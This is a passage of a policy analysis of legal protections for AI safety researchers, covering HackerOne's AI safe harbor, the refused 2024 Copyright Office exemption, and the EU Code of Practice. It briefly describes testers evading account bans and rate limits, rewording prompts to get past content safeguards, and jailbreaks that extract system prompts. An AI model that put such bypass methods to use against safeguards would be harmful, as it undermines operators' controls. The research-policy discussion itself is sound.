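The clearest later result of the proposal is HackerOne's safe harbor statement for AI, a standard text that any company can adopt. HackerOne had long offered its customers a similar statement for security research. It lists among its influences the June 2024 memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre and a 2025 follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI.

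HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* closely follows the legal half of the March 2024 proposal. A company that adopts it promises not to sue good-faith researchers, exempts them from terms of service that would interfere with the research, and will vouch for them on request if someone else sues. The company also promises not to report them, which the proposal's model wording did not include.

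The definition of research fits Southen's work unusually well. It includes testing for an "unintended outcome", such as a film frame that appears when nobody has named a film, and it does not require researchers to belong to an institution. HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone what counts as good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement.

Southen would have had trouble meeting two of the conditions. The statement covers only research that the tester reports to the company, and Southen went straight to the public. The tester must also use the findings mainly to promote the safety or security of the system or its users. Southen could have pointed to customers who risked infringing without knowing it, but he was at least as concerned about the artists and studios whose work Midjourney had copied. A company that wanted to exclude him could have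 argued that he was campaigning for copyright owners.

Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI statement, whereas its security statement is on by default for new programs. Adopting the AI statement does not change which systems or flaws a program covers, so a company could display the badge and still exclude the images its model makes. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy has an empty field for the AI statement. This is weak evidence by itself that Anthropic has not adopted the statement, but it is consistent with the policy, in which Anthropic keeps the sole discretion that HackerOne advises against.

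The statement also makes no explicit promise about accounts. The exemption from the terms of service would help a researcher banned for breaking a particular rule, such as Midjourney's intellectual property clause, but it would help much less against Midjourney's separate right to ban anyone for any reason. Southen could have reported his findings first, met every condition in the statement, and still lost his account.

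## Attempts to put researcher protection into public rules

According to Klyman and colleagues, multiple AI companies had indicated by June 2024 that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. By then, several people who co-wrote the safe harbor proposal had already taken part of their case to the US Copyright Office.

### The request to the Copyright Office

Section 1201 bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office, studies requests for temporary exemptions and advises the Librarian of Congress, who decides whether to grant them. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of copyrighted works over the next three years, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024).

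In the summer of 2023, months before Southen's tests, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an AI exemption limited to research into bias. Other supporters, including HackerOne and the advocacy group Hacking Policy Council, asked for a broader one. Klyman, Longpre and other academics joined them in March 2024 as the Joint Academic Researchers, two weeks after publishing the safe harbor paper.

The final wording of the proposed exemption appears in Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a letter summarizing a meeting with the U.S. Copyright Office that August. The exemption would have let people bypass technical measures to test an AI system for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". Testers would have had to avoid harming anyone, use what they learned mainly to make the system more trustworthy, and not help anyone infringe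 copyright.

In some ways this suited Southen better than the March 2024 proposal. Its list of subjects included infringement, and it did not require testers to belong to an institution, register a plan or delay publication. But they had to work on a lawfully acquired machine, or on someone else's computers with the owner's authorization. Midjourney's model runs on its own computers, so Southen would have needed permission from Midjourney, which was banning him.

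The exemption would not have kept his account open either. Its supporters wrote that it would not change terms of service or anyone's ability to apply them. They wanted to remove a legal risk that Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council described at a hearing in April 2024. In his example, a company suspends a researcher for testing its AI system, and the researcher opens a new account with a new email address and perhaps a new credit card, although the terms allow only one account per person. If the suspension is a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted software, opening the new account might count as bypassing it, and the researcher could face a claim under Section 1201 as well as another ban.

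Southen had done almost exactly this, and the academics used his case in their comment without naming him. They wrongly told the office that Midjourney had responded to his tests by adding its warning about collecting money from infringers, which was older than the tests. The intellectual property clause that Midjourney did add would have supported their argument better because it threatens legal action as well as a ban. The mistake probably did no damage, since the Register took the correct clause from Marcus and Southen's article, which the supporters had also cited.

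### Supporters and opponents

The Justice Department's computer crime and intellectual property section backed the exemption. It thought good-faith research into harmful AI outputs deserved the same treatment as security research, and that the existing security exemption might not be broad enough to cover it. Senator Mark Warner also urged the office to consider extending that exemption to bias and other harmful outputs.

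The opponents included the App Association, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition called Joint Creators. The coalition included the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, so the studios' own lobbyists opposed an exemption that listed infringement among the things outsiders could look for. Disney and Universal later sued Midjourney over the kind of image Southen had found.

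Opponents worried that the proposed exemption was too broad. It covered any computer program on a machine "on which an AI system operates", and Steven Englund, the coalition's lawyer, pointed out that AI features were turning up in video games and streaming services. An exemption for testing chatbots could therefore have been used to justify breaking the digital locks on films. This was a fair criticism of the drafting, but it had little to do with someone typing prompts into an image generator. The Register later narrowed the proposal to generative AI that customers use over the internet.

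Morgan Reed of the App Association raised another objection, which bears more directly on Southen. According to the transcript of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), Reed said that a tester who doesn't contact the company first is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker", and that blocking such a person's credit card and email address is good security practice. He asked whether the supporters wanted to stop companies from doing this, or only to avoid a copyright claim afterwards. Geiger replied that neither Section 1201 nor any exemption to it would stop a company from suspending accounts.

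That answer was legally correct, but it conceded the point that mattered most to Southen. Englund said later in the hearing that if fear of breaking a service's terms was stopping research projects, "nothing else is going to matter", because the office could not protect anyone from those terms.

### The October 2024 decision

On 18 October 2024, Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the exemption. The Librarian of Congress adopted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Perlmutter called the research socially important and thought it probably did not infringe copyright. Suzy Wilson, the office's general counsel, said the refusal was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, which was "not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office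 Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

Perlmutter gave two main reasons in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The first was that the obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms. Companies wrote the terms and closed the accounts, and they could keep doing both whatever she decided about Section 1201. She cited the safe harbor paper, in which Longpre and colleagues warned that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions. They had written this to explain why researchers needed a second promise, about accounts, but Perlmutter used it to show that an exemption would not solve the problem.

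Her other reason was that the testers were probably not bypassing anything in the legal sense. She examined the three kinds of barrier the supporters had described.

| Barrier | How testers get around it | Why Section 1201 probably does not apply | Southen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Open a new one after a ban | The new login is valid, so nobody has defeated the login system | Did this repeatedly |
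| Limits on how fast a person can send requests | Wait longer between requests, or change internet address | Waiting complies with the limit, and the limit does not control access to a work | Not reported |
| Safeguards on content | Word the prompt so that the model answers anyway | The system handles the prompt like any other | Used short, ordinary prompts |

The reasoning on accounts is the most useful to Southen. A login system is a standard example of a measure that Section 1201 protects, and someone who hacked into one could break the law. But most federal district courts to consider the question have held that using a valid login, even without permission, does not count as bypassing the system. Perlmutter agreed but added that she was not endorsing the conduct.

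The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a part of the Commerce Department that the Register must consult, supported an exemption but agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits. Unlike her, it thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives it, could count as bypassing a technical measure. It was also more willing to believe researchers who said that Section 1201 deterred them. These disagreements would have made little difference to Southen, who was seeking film frames and was not deterred.

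### How the office treated Southen's bans

Perlmutter accepted Southen's case as some evidence that account controls hinder research, but not as evidence that Section 1201 does. Midjourney had not threatened him with a claim under that law. Its new clause mentioned "legal action" only in general terms and did not single him out. He had also opened more accounts and finished the project.

Her last point shows why Southen was an awkward example. The supporters had to show that Section 1201 stopped people from doing research, and he had carried on regardless. Someone who gave up after the first ban would have been a better example, but only if they could say they quit because they feared this law, not because they were tired of losing accounts.

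Boucher, who also lost an account after press coverage of his tests, wrote on his blog that he was "not able to continue this research" because opening a second account might make him liable under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Perlmutter complained that the record contained no specific example of research that Section 1201 had deterred, so his statement does not seem to have reached her, or at least not to have persuaded her. It would have been relevant evidence, though perhaps not enough, because she also wanted an objective basis for the fear. As she read the law, opening a new account with a valid login didn't provide one.

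Perlmutter also noted that Marcus and Southen's article did not show that replacing the accounts had taken much time or money. She objected that the safe harbor paper cited no support for its claim that such suspensions cost "hundreds of dollars". Southen co-wrote the paper and knew what he had spent, so a short statement from him would have answered her objection about cost, though it would not have shown that Section 1201 was to blame.

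The refusal to grant the exemption probably left Southen no worse off. Perlmutter warned that an exemption could imply that everyone outside it was breaking the law, and the proposed wording would have excluded Southen because he lacked Midjourney's authorization. He has an official opinion that opening new accounts probably did not violate Section 1201. The opinion does not settle how a court would rule or prevent Midjourney from banning him. It also does not cover the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the proposed exemption would have left in force too.

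The 2024 exemptions last three years, so the next decision is due in October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office invited supporters to try again if they could show that Section 1201 itself was limiting AI research. Better evidence might help someone who breaks through a real technical barrier, but Perlmutter's other suggestion, that Congress might act, is more promising for someone with Southen's problem.

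### What the authors asked of Congress

Klyman and colleagues made two requests of Congress in their June 2024 memo. They wrote that a copyright exemption alone would not be enough, because researchers could still face claims under other laws.

Their first request was to expand a bug bounty at the Defense Department. Congress had told the department to pay outsiders for finding security flaws in the AI models it was adopting, and the memo contains draft wording to add "unsafe model behaviors". The department would then have paid for safety testing and given testers a place to report their results. This would have done little for Southen, because the bounty covered only models the department was adopting, and producing a picture of the Joker is not clearly an unsafe behavior.

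The second request concerned the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill with a safe harbor for research on social media. Klyman and colleagues thought the bill probably left out the large generative AI platforms and wanted Congress to include them. They also wanted AI companies to share data with researchers. An amended bill might have protected an artist from legal claims, depending on how Congress defined research and platforms. But neither request mentions account bans, even though the memo begins with a complaint that companies implicitly threaten researchers with bans.

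### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has addressed account bans more directly. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Closing an evaluator's account for either reason would presumably count as technical retaliation, so the promise would cover both halves of the March 2024 proposal.

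Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company cannot normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. For Southen, that period would have ended in early February 2024, well before the 90 days in the March 2024 proposal would have run out.

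The Code would still not have covered Southen. The promise is part of a scheme in which companies choose evaluators from applicants, and he had not applied to any company. The chapter also applies only to the most powerful models and to large-scale dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Copied film frames fall under a separate copyright chapter, in which signatories promise to reduce infringing output and accept complaints from rights holders. That chapter contains no equivalent promise to testers, and Southen did not hold the rights to the films.

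OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the Code by August 2025, while Meta had refused. Midjourney was not on the Commission's list.
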